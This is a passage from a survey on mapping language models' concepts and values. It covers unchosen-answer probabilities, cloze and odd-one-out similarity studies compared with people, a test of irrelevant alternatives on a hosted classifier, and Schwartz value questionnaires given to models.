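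Google has also restricted access to log-probabilities. J_Kvt reported in a developer forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. A reply confirmed that this was intentional for all 3.X models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 returns an error when asked for them.

Researchers can see every logit of an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters. Some companies also run these models for customers and return the probabilities of the top tokens. LangChain, a software library, documents this option for two hosts, Together and Fireworks. Most direct evidence about unchosen answers will therefore come from open-weight models.

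Tuning also affects which formats work. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared three base models with three that had further training, mostly to follow instructions. Listing the options in the prompt led both kinds of models to put more probability on those options, but it substantially reduced the accuracy of two of the base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B. Listing the options can therefore put a base model at a disadvantage. If they are left out, though, a tuned model may put some of its probability on synonyms instead, so neither format alone can isolate how tuning changed the model's concepts.

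### Words that fill the same blank

Psychologists have long asked people to fill in a missing word in a sentence. The proportion of people who give a particular word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares people's answers with the predictions of Pythia, a family of base models that differ mainly in size. The study used models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and 3,085 English sentence openings, each completed by at least 100 people.

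One opening was "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People's five most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model favored "swarm", "bee", two word fragments that probably begin "hive" and "wasp", and "colony".

Across all the openings, the largest model's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.49. The model gave common human answers too little probability. For example, it assigned only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people supplied. Counting only words that people had given didn't remove this problem.

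The researchers then used words that fill the same blanks to map meaning. They listed the 40 most common answers to each blank and counted how often two words appeared in the same list. Suppose "bee" and "wasp" each appear in the lists for 100 of 3,000 blanks. By chance, they would appear together about 3.3 times. If they actually appear together 20 times, that is 6 times as often as expected, and their association is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. The researchers set negative associations to zero. They then reduced each word's associations to a shorter list of numbers and used the angle between two lists to measure how similar the words were.

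The researchers made one map from people's answers and one from each model's, then compared each model's map with the human one using representational similarity analysis. Every model's map correlated strongly with the human map, generally more strongly for larger models. The correlation fell as the researchers kept more dimensions, so the maps agreed better on broad structure than on detail. In the human map, the nearest neighbors of "bee" were "fly", "ant", "mosquito", "insect" and "butterfly". In the map from a model with 160 million parameters, they were "mosquito", "sting", "snake", "spider" and "bug".

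A second comparison used the largest Pythia model's internal numerical representation of each word, averaged over the blanks that the word filled. The researchers found each word's 20 nearest neighbors in the human and model maps, and measured overlap by dividing the number of shared neighbors by the number that appeared in either list. The overlap was 48.7 percent for a model with 70 million parameters and 49.8 percent for the one with 2.8 billion, or about 13 shared neighbors out of 20 in both cases. For the single nearest neighbor, the overlap reached 66 percent. Larger models had a small advantage with 20 neighbors and no significant advantage with fewer.

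The overlap probably exaggerates the agreement, because one model supplied the representations for both maps. "Bee" and "wasp" may be neighbors in both because that model represents them similarly in any sentence. Assigning words to blanks at random would show how much overlap arises this way. The maps based on shared lists don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that unchosen words contain human-like structure.

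Some of the structure in a model's answers comes from common phrases. Jacobs and Grobol also predicted the missing words from counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia. These predictions correlated at 0.57 with those of the 70-million-parameter model but at only 0.44 with those of the largest model. Across all the models, the count-based predictions were much closer to the models' answers than to people's. A small model's map may therefore partly show which words often follow one another.

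### What unchosen classes teach another network

Distillation shows what a second network can learn from the probabilities of unchosen answers. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network only on images of the digits 7 and 8, together with a large network's probabilities for all ten digits. The small network misclassified 47.3 percent of the full test set. After they reduced its tendency to answer "7" or "8", its error rate fell to 13.2 percent, although it had not been trained on images of the other eight digits.

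They also used unchosen categories to group concepts. A Google image classifier sorted pictures into 15,000 categories, and the researchers clustered those it often predicted together. One cluster contained "bridge", "suspension bridge", "viaduct" and "chimney", another several car models, and a third "tea party", "Easter" and "baby shower". These groups make sense, but they mix different kinds of relation. For example, a viaduct is a kind of bridge, but a chimney may only look like part of one.

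Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, compared the internal features of large image classifiers, small networks trained to match them (distilled networks), and small networks with ordinary training. The distilled networks shared 170 groups of features with the large ones, while the ordinary small networks shared 96. The distilled networks also used about 60 features per image, almost the same number as the large ones, compared with 71 for the ordinary small networks. Matching a large network's probabilities can therefore transfer some of its internal organization. The transfer is far from complete, since Nielsen and colleagues found only moderately similar representations after standard distillation on the same set of photographs.

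Kang and Kim also compared the large network's average probabilities for the wrong categories with the mistakes of a separately trained small network, and found a correlation of 0.85. But the overlap in the probability the two networks gave to the same wrong categories was only 0.38. The networks were much more alike in which categories they confused than in how often they confused them. Much of the pattern seems to come from the photographs, so a map drawn from it may reflect the categories more than the particular network.

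### Generic and learned structure in logits

Some regularities in unchosen options would appear even if a model had learned nothing. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits of ten language models from highest to lowest at each position in ten books. The r-th highest logit closely followed

z(r) ≈ μ − α ln r

Here μ sets the overall level and α determines how quickly the logits fall. The formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation among the top 2,000 logits, but it fit sorted random numbers from a normal distribution about equally well. The shape alone is therefore not evidence of learning. Similarly, a Thurstonian model fit Revelle's random rankings nearly perfectly.

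Training increased the slope α from about 0.2 in untrained models to between 1.4 and 1.7 in trained ones. The tenth most likely token has 63 percent of the probability of the most likely one at a slope of 0.2, and 3 percent at a slope of 1.5. The slope also tended to be steeper when a model was more certain and predicted the next word better.

When an interface reveals only the top tokens, this regularity can be used to estimate the remaining probabilities. Narashiman and colleagues kept the 500 highest logits and used the formula to estimate the rest, which reproduced the sorted probabilities almost exactly. But the formula gives the probability of, say, the 3,000th token without identifying it, so it cannot show whether "teapot" ranks above "carrot". Mapping concepts requires that information.

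### A test of irrelevant alternatives

A map with fixed positions also assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relation between the others. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this assumption, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), on Jev. Jev is a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing a reply. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, materials and analysis, then made 299,463 calls to one version of the model.

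The texts were banking questions, requests to a digital assistant and news stories, and Jev had to choose the right label for each. For each text, A was the right label and B was the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. The researchers measured the log-odds of A over B with only those two options and again after adding a third. The main analysis used 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which both labels had a probability of at least 0.05.

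Jev's answers vary slightly between identical calls, so some change would appear even if the third option had no effect. The researchers therefore repeated every measurement. To estimate the typical size of the systematic shift, they squared the change in the log-odds, subtracted the part that variation between repeats could explain, averaged the result over texts and took the square root.

On the two main sets of texts, every kind of added option shifted the log-odds, by 0.20 to 0.52 nats compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A news topic added to a list of banking labels got at most 0.1 percent of the probability but still shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. An option similar to A or B shifted them by 0.24 to 0.32, and a paraphrase of B by 0.43 to 0.52. A shift of 0.3 nats can change a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76. On the banking questions, Jev's top choice changed in 5 to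 6 percent of cases for most kinds of added option and in 15 percent for the paraphrase.

Part of the shift had a consistent direction. An added option similar to B took probability mainly from B. It moved the log-odds toward A by an average of 0.10 nats when it was last in the list and 0.18 nats when it was first. An added option similar to A had no detectable average effect when it was last.

Adding the paraphrase is like adding a blue bus to a choice that already includes a red one, so it can help distinguish Luce's formula from elimination by aspects. The table compares the predictions of both with Jev's average probabilities for the 547 texts in this test.

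| | A (right label) | B (wrong label) | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | |
| Luce's prediction | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

Jev's probability for A was close to what elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase of B got only about a third of the probability that the two wordings shared. The log-odds of A over B rose by 0.365 nats. Luce's formula predicts no change, and elimination by aspects predicts a rise of 0.693 nats. Neither passed the preregistered test. The paraphrase seems to act as a partial substitute for B, though in a quarter of cases Jev gave it a higher probability than B.

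The shifts grew with the number of options. With unrelated labels, they rose from 0.26 nats for a list of 4 to 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. Labels from the same subject caused smaller shifts, reaching 0.80 nats for 255. Adding unrelated labels also moved the log-odds against the right answer and reduced accuracy from 85.3 to 81.4 percent. Even 128 other questions in the same call had almost no effect.

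Rajput and colleagues also tried asking a separate yes/no question about each option. This nearly eliminated the dependence, and the ratio of the "yes" probabilities shifted by at most 0.02 nats. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than giving Jev the whole list. Separate questions measure how well each option fits by itself, so they may lose information from comparing similar options.

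Two other systems show how much the method matters. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then divides each score by the total, so it should satisfy IIA by design. Adding an option shifted its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary base model, a prompt listing all the options and read the probability of each option's name. Adding an option shifted its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

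The Qwen result is the most relevant to maps of language models but also the least certain. The comparison of the two systems was exploratory, and Qwen chose correctly between A and B only 55 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. A stronger or tuned model might be more stable. The Jev results are more certain, but they cover only one version of one model classifying short texts. Claude wrote the paraphrases and checked a sample of the similar options, because the researchers had no human reviewer.

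### What a map of unchosen answers can claim

These experiments support maps of broad groups better than maps with precise distances. In an earlier example, a wolf and a dog were 1.46 nats apart, the average of two log-odds. If adding an option shifted both log-odds by 0.9 nats in the same direction, which is within the range for Qwen, the distance would become 0.56 or 2.36 nats. A researcher could reasonably claim that wolves are closer to dogs than to teapots if that order holds for many lists of options, in both the cloze and the multiple-choice formats. A claim that wolves are exactly twice as close to dogs as to foxes would need much stronger evidence.

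Even a stable grouping may not be specific to one model. Different image classifiers tend to confuse the same categories, and Pythia models of very different sizes put similar words near each other. To claim that a map describes a particular model, a researcher would need to show that it predicts that model's new choices better than another model's map does.

The evidence that these probabilities can map a model's values is weaker still. The experiments here measured word meanings, image categories and text labels, and none tested whether the probability of an unchosen answer reflects how much a model values it. If someone asks a model what it would save from a fire, "photographs" may be a likely answer because people often say it. Its probability alone cannot show whether the model prefers photographs or is predicting what people usually write.

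## Concept maps from similarity judgments, compared with people

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with unchosen answers by asking a model directly which things are alike. They choose the comparisons themselves, don't need access to token probabilities, and can ask people the same questions. The resulting concept maps resemble people's in many ways, but how closely depends on the kind of property and on how the researchers ask.

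### A map of 1,854 objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models judged the same triples of objects that 12,340 online workers had judged in an earlier study. These triples came from the 1,854 objects that Zheng and colleagues used. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini and the people saw photographs.

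The researchers fitted a SPoSE map to each set of choices. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, but the researchers kept 66 to match the existing human map. They then tested each map on new choices by the same chooser. GPT-3.5's map predicted 56.7 percent of GPT-3.5's choices, Gemini's map predicted 63.4 percent of Gemini's, and the human map predicted 64.1 percent of people's. Random guessing would predict 33.3 percent.

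No map could score 100 percent, because both people and models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. The best possible scores, or noise ceilings, estimated from repeated answers, were 65.1 percent for GPT-3.5, 73.8 for Gemini and 67.2 for people. The paper reports that the maps reached 87, 86 and 95 percent of these ceilings, but guessing would reach about half. The maps achieved 74, 74 and 91 percent of the possible improvement over guessing.

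The models' ceilings are surprisingly low, given that the researchers used a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a gap of 0.05 nats between two options becomes 5 nats, which gives the more likely option a probability of 0.99. Answers to a repeated question should hardly have varied, so something besides ordinary sampling may have changed them.

### Matching the dimensions

For each dimension of the models' maps, ten of the authors looked at twelve photographs of objects with high values on it and suggested labels of one or two words. The lead authors then chose a final label. They considered 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones easy to interpret. The authors named the models' dimensions themselves, when names for the human map were already available, so similar labels are weaker evidence of agreement than similar numbers.

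Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. This threshold is lenient, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance.

All three maps had dimensions for animals, food and technology. Only the human map had separate dimensions for red, white and black. GPT-3.5 made some finer distinctions of meaning, such as between wild animals and livestock, or between frozen treats and hot drinks. Its map needed only the three to eight most important dimensions for each object to keep at least 95 percent of its performance, while the human map needed seven to thirteen.

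GPT-3.5's descriptions defined each kind of object, so they usually didn't mention the color of the particular one in the photograph. The missing colors therefore don't show that the model knew nothing about color. Du and colleagues report that more detailed descriptions of the individual pictures made models' choices more like people's.

### Comparison with brain activity

Du and colleagues also compared the maps with brain scans taken while four people looked at photographs of everyday scenes. These photographs were not among the 1,854 objects, so the researchers first used CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, to estimate where each one belonged on the 66 dimensions.

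They then used RSA to test whether photographs that were close together on a map also produced similar patterns of brain activity. GPT-3.5's map did about 60 percent as well as the human map, and Gemini's about 85 percent. A second method predicted the activity at each point in the brain from a photograph's position on the map. On this test GPT-3.5's map did 90 percent as well as the human one, and Gemini's nearly matched it. The agreement was strongest in areas that respond to scenes, bodies and faces.

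Some of this agreement may come from CLIP, which supplied the information about the photographs for every map. But CLIP's own map matched the brain data less well than Gemini's did, so Gemini's choices seem to have contributed too.

### Choosing the same odd one out as people

A map can summarize a model's choices well even if people would choose differently. E, Du and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with people directly in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, using 453,642 triples. They tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that accepts pictures, and then trained each on the dimensions of the human map. The best possible score was 68.7 percent.

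| Model | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Trained on human dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The largest model did little better than guessing when it had to answer immediately, but its answers matched people's 18 percentage points more often when it could reason first. Its concept map would therefore look very different depending on whether the researcher allowed reasoning.

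For training, the researchers used the human map to work out why people made each choice. In an earlier example, a wolf had the values (2, 0) for being an animal and being found in homes, a dog had (1, 1) and a teapot (0, 1). SPoSE gave a probability of 0.67 that people would pair the wolf with the dog. Removing the home dimension raises this to 0.79, while removing the animal dimension lowers it to 0.21. Removing the animal dimension changes the probability more, so the researchers would treat that dimension as the reason for the choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and Qwen3-VL learned to produce both the explanation and the choice.

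The trained models agreed with people 0.8 to 4.7 percentage points more often than the untrained models did after reasoning. Simply naming the relevant dimension in the prompt didn't work, and it lowered the smallest model's score from 53.4 to 49.0 percent. Training also raised scores on one general test of questions about pictures by three to four points, but lowered scores on another by up to 3.6.

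E and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a single dimension for each triple oversimplifies human judgment, and that some of the written explanations contain errors. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* trained an image network directly on people's odd-one-out choices, and the network reached 61.7 percent against a ceiling of 66.7 percent.

### Colors, sounds and rocks

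Sensations are a harder test for a model trained only on text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colors, consonants, musical pitches and other sensations were. The ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. Maps built from the ratings recovered the color wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes rise steadily and notes an octave apart lie above one another.

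Models that accept pictures can judge appearances without a verbal description. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, showed several of them every pair of 360 photographs of rocks and asked for a similarity rating from 1 to 9. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the probabilities are 0.2 for a rating of 5, 0.5 for 6 and 0.3 for 7, the average is 6.1. This average can differ between pairs that would all have received a 6.

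The researchers used nonmetric MDS to turn the ratings into eight-dimensional maps, then rotated and stretched them to fit a human map of the same rocks. GPT-4o's map correlated with the human map at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for hue (how red or green the rocks were). When GPT-4o's map had ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. With 360 rocks, two extra dimensions of random noise would hardly have changed that correlation, so GPT-4o's ratings did contain information about hue.

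Sanders and colleagues next used the maps to predict how people would sort rocks into categories. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten geological types. To make the predictions, the team used a model by coauthor Robert Nosofsky that combines Shepard's exponential curve with Luce's formula. It adds up a rock's similarity to the known examples of each type, and the probability of choosing a type is that type's share of the total. In the simplest case, if a rock is at a distance of 1 from each of two examples of granite and 2 from each of two examples of basalt, the probability of "granite" is 2e⁻¹ / (2e⁻¹ + 2e⁻²), or 0.73. The full version also allows for guessing and for differences in how decisively people choose.

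The table gives the percentage of the variation in people's answers that each map explained, first alone and then with five further properties of the rocks.

| Source of the map | Map alone | With five further properties |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 89.0% |
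| ResNet-50 (image classifier) | 55.0% | 84.0% |

GPT-4o's map predicted people's categories better than a map of people's own similarity ratings. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was noisy, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o provided a cleaner version of the same structure. GPT-4o's advantage nearly disappeared once the prediction included the five further properties. The study covers only rocks, and the researchers note that similar maps don't show that people and models use the same features of a picture or process them in the same way.

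### Properties that models learn less well

A similarity rating combines many properties, so a good overall match with people can hide a poor match on some of them. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested properties separately by asking GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words. They compared the answers with two published collections of human ratings. Seven questions, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not about a particular sense or action. Six were about how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including bodily sensations such as hunger. Five were about how much they experience it through actions with different parts of the body.

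The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for the seven general questions, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for actions.

All six successes on senses and actions were GPT-4's. For touch and vision, it agreed with individual people more than they agreed with each other. The paper's title therefore describes the three weaker models better than it describes GPT-4. GPT-4 fell furthest short on hearing.

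Agreeing with individuals as well as they agree with each other is also a fairly low standard. If each person's ratings are half shared opinion and half personal variation, two people's ratings will correlate at 0.5, but the shared opinion will correlate at 0.71 with either person's. A model can therefore meet the standard by learning a rough version of the average opinion.

Xu and colleagues also compared maps that combined all the questions in each group. OpenAI's models matched people slightly less well for the senses than for general properties, and much less well for actions. Google's models did much worse on both the senses and actions. The researchers suggest that people may write less about bodily actions than about sights and sounds, or that concepts of actions may depend more on having a body.

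GPT-4 and Gemini learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was larger for properties that people associate with vision. This association explained 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's advantage across the 18 questions, compared with 26 percent for Gemini's advantage over PaLM. The newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pictures.

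More recent models have improved unevenly too. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared models' and people's ratings of words on ten dimensions of meaning. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were all closer to people than GPT-3.5 was, but the improvement in larger models varied by dimension.

### Agreement between different tasks

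If a map describes concepts that belong to the model, different ways of asking about them should produce similar maps. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They made three maps from human data. For one, Belgian students had listed features of each thing in Dutch, and other people had checked which features applied to which things. For another, American workers chose which of two things was more similar to a third. For the last, American workers rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

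The researchers gave the same tasks to OpenAI's GPT-3 and measured how well one map accounted for the distances in another, after Procrustes alignment.

| Maps compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature lists and triples | 96% | 72% |
| Feature lists and ratings | 84% | less than 50% |
| Triples and ratings | 72% | less than 50% |

Suresh and colleagues concluded that people use a stable core of concepts in every task, and that language models may lack such a core. They pointed out that a model represents each word differently depending on the surrounding text, so a new task might change how the model organizes the same things.

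GPT-3 may also have done poorly simply because it was bad at using a seven-point scale. Its feature lists and triples agreed with each other as well as people's triples and ratings did. Only its ratings were less consistent with the other measures, and they accounted for just 51 percent of the variation in people's ratings. The ratings of FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, didn't even separate the tools from the reptiles reliably. Asking the models to reason first made only some of them more consistent, and none became as consistent as people.

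The choice of items probably made the human maps look more consistent than they would for a wider range of items. People's maps separated the living things from the tools but mostly showed little structure within each group. That one shared division can make two maps agree closely, as with the animals and tools in an earlier example. A stricter test would use only reptiles, or many categories at once.

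Researchers still cite this result as a general difference between people and models, for example in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), but the evidence from newer models is less clear. Xu and colleagues compared ratings of how much a word involves the hands and arms with ratings of how easily one can grasp the thing it names. The correlation was 0.68 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for people, so GPT-4 was at least as consistent as people on these two related questions.

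Models may be more consistent than people about emotions. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asked models and people, in two formats, what distinguishes one emotion from another. The models' answers agreed more between formats than people's did, and different models agreed with each other more than different groups of people did. But the models' concepts were not fully human-like, because the models drew sharper boundaries between emotions than people do.

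Other tasks still show differences between models and people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) built networks from people's and models' word associations. The networks grouped words in partly similar ways, but the human networks better predicted separate ratings of how pleasant, exciting or concrete the words were. Qwen3-VL, a fairly recent model, also gave very different answers to the same task depending on whether it reasoned first.

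These findings suggest that language models need not be as inconsistent as GPT-3. But they don't show that the leading models of 2026 would pass the original test, which requires one model's feature lists, triples and ratings for the same things to match.

### What makes a model's map more human-like

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open-weight models. Each model judged 35,000 triples of words for 128 of the 1,854 objects, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in the human map each model's map explained.

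Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than base models, and this training remained the strongest predictor of agreement when the researchers accounted for other differences in design and training. Larger models also tended to match people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and agreement, but the width of a model's internal layers mattered more than its total number of parameters. The main results were similar for a set of 213 emotion words.

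Tuning may have changed the models' answers more than their concepts. A base model that often misunderstands the question will give noisy choices, so its map will match the human one less well than a tuned model's, even if both represent the objects in the same way. Scores on an instruction-following test correlated with human-likeness at 0.68, which fits this explanation. Studdiford and colleagues also found that tuned models grouped objects from the same category more tightly, so tuning may have changed the concepts too.

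Models trained on pictures did not match people any better. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, training on pictures predicted a slightly worse match, although the study included few such models. Xu and colleagues measured something different in GPT-4, which could explain why their results seem to conflict with these. Training on pictures could improve a model's ratings of visual properties without improving its judgments of overall similarity between named objects.

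More capable models don't always have more human-like concept maps. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, yet several open models with much lower scores matched people better. All these results are correlations across existing models, and the researchers note that testing causes would require training new models that differ in one respect at a time.

### The objection from word statistics

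A model could match a human map just by learning which words appear in similar contexts. "Wolf" and "dog" both appear near "fur" and "howl", while "teapot" appears near "cup". Studdiford and colleagues tested FastText, an older and much smaller system that gives each word a single list of numbers based on the words around it. FastText cannot answer questions or reason, but its map matched the human one well. Much of the agreement about common objects may therefore require only word statistics.

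On other tasks, language models have done better than such systems. In Suresh and colleagues' study, the map from GPT-3's checked feature lists matched all three human maps better than the map from word2vec, another system that learns from neighboring words. The rock study is even harder to explain by word statistics, because the models compared unlabeled photographs. Word statistics may have helped the models learn what to look for, but could not show how similar two particular pictures were.

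Even if the structure comes from word statistics, it may not be superficial. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had models infer concepts from context, and found that the resulting representations predicted human judgments and resembled patterns of brain activity. It argues that predicting text is enough to learn important aspects of human concepts. On this view, tracing the structure to word statistics doesn't settle whether a model has concepts.

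To find out what a language model adds, a researcher could measure how well its map predicts the human one after accounting for a map from word statistics. Suppose the correlation with the human map is 0.7 for the language model and 0.6 for FastText, and the correlation between the two systems is 0.7. The partial correlation between the language model and people is

(0.7 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49

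The language model would then contain a good deal of human-like structure that FastText lacks. If the model's correlation with the human map were only 0.42, the partial correlation would be zero, and word statistics could explain the whole match.

### The objection from human training data

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so comparing them with people may seem circular. The problem would be most serious if a model had already seen the human answers. The human odd-one-out choices and many word ratings are available online. Xu and colleagues repeated part of their study with other collections of ratings and got similar results, but those collections were public, so this doesn't rule out memorization.

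But memorization alone is unlikely to explain the pattern of successes and failures, because the human ratings of actions were also published and most of the models reproduced them poorly. A better safeguard against memorization would be to collect new human judgments about unfamiliar objects after a model's training has ended.

Even a model that has never seen the human answers it is compared with has read many descriptions of the world by people. Its agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that any intelligent system would independently arrive at the same concepts, but it can still be good evidence of what the model has learned. Similarly, it isn't circular to test someone's French against that of native speakers, even if they learned it from French speakers.

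The problem is more direct when a model is trained on human similarity judgments. The agreement between E and colleagues' models and people on new triples of the same objects mainly showed that the training had worked. The researchers therefore looked for independent evidence in brain scans, and found that the models' internal representations had become more similar to people's brain activity. But they considered any decreases in similarity negligible and replaced them with a value close to zero before drawing their brain maps, so the maps can show only improvements.

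Training a model on human data doesn't guarantee close agreement with people. E and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on data from a very large number of psychology experiments. It matched people's choices 52.0 percent of the time, less often than any of the untrained Qwen3-VL models did after reasoning. Even the models trained on the human dimensions scored about 12 points below the ceiling.

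## Value maps from questionnaires and rankings, compared with people

Concept maps don't show what a model rates as important, so researchers have also given models the value questionnaires and sorting tasks that psychologists use with people. Much of this work tests for the Schwartz value circle, a well-established pattern in human answers.

### The Schwartz value circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across many situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. *Whose Values?* (2025) recounts how the theory developed. In 1992, Schwartz identified ten values from the questionnaire answers of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version of the theory has 19 values and draws on answers from 6,059 people in ten countries.

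Values that are easy to pursue together are neighbors on the circle, and values that conflict lie opposite each other. Self-direction is close to stimulation (the desire for novelty and excitement) and opposite conformity. The circle has four broad regions. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence, which is concern for other people and for nature. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) reports that a few values span two regions, including "face", or protecting one's public image. Schwartz regards the values as a continuum, like the colors on a color wheel, so the borders between them are partly a matter of convention.

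The circle comes from people's answers. The current questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value, such as "It is important to him to have a good time." Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Researchers average the three answers for each value, then subtract the respondent's average across all 57. Someone who averages 5 on the security descriptions and 4.5 overall scores +0.5 on security. This subtraction, called centering, removes differences in how readily people agree with everything.

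The researchers then correlate every pair of values across respondents. People who score high on stimulation tend to score high on self-direction and low on conformity. *Value Faces* (2026), which rated the values people displayed in conversations, found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighboring values and −0.17 between opposite values. One common formula converts a correlation r into a distance of √(2(1 − r)), which gives 1.22 for neighbors and 1.53 for opposites. When researchers apply multidimensional scaling (MDS) to such distances from human answers, the values form a rough circle.

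The circle shows which values rise and fall together, but not which ones people put first. If every respondent reversed every answer, so that 6 became 1 and 5 became 2, their priorities would be reversed, but the correlations would stay the same, and so would the circle. Researchers have to look at the average scores to learn what people or models put first.

### A model is not a population

One person's answers give only one score for each value, which isn't enough to calculate correlations between values. A single language model that gives the same answers every time presents the same problem, because its scores have no variance and the correlations are undefined. Researchers therefore have to create variation in the answers, and the resulting map may describe the source of that variation more than the model's values.

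Researchers can build a value map by asking one model the same questions many times, but that map shows only which answers vary together. They can ask the model to answer as different characters, which shows how it predicts different people would answer. They can also treat many models as the population, but that map shows how models differ from each other, and an individual model may not organize its values that way.

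Centering can also create misleading negative correlations. Because the 19 centered scores add up to zero, even random answers would have an average correlation of −1/18, or about −0.06. Negative correlations alone are therefore not evidence that values conflict, though random answers would not put the values in the right order around a circle.

A model's answers to repeated questions may vary less than the answers of a human population. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, using 625 scenarios. They placed the answers in the same ten-value space as those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Of the 21 models they describe in detail, 11 varied less than the people of any country. Most models' typical answers were also further from those of the closest country than the two most different countries were from each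 other (0.484). The comparison of variation is loose, however, because the human variation is between people, while each model's variation is between scenarios and repetitions.

### Asking a model to play many people

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. They used five kinds of prompt and ran each one 300 times at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. They compared the models' answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

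The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other prompts told the model to answer as a particular person. For example, the "value anchor" prompt described someone devoted to one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The researchers took these descriptions from a different questionnaire that measures the same values. They made a map from each set of answers with MDS, fitted it to the human map with Procrustes alignment, and added up the remaining squared distances, so a perfect match would score 0.

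| Person described in the prompt | Lowest misfit | Highest misfit |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic prompt) | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Title and surname | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Short biography written by the model | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Someone devoted to one value | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Only the value anchors reliably produced a human-like circle. With the basic prompt, models either gave nearly the same answers every time or answered questions about the same value inconsistently. At temperature 0, the only planned difference between these runs was whether the descriptions referred to men or women. Gemma 2 27B gave some values exactly the same score in every run, so Rozen and colleagues couldn't calculate its correlations.

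The anchors work because they also change the scores of other values. The anchored value scored highest on average, its neighbors on the circle also scored high, and the values opposite it scored low. In most models, the scores roughly followed a sine wave around the circle.

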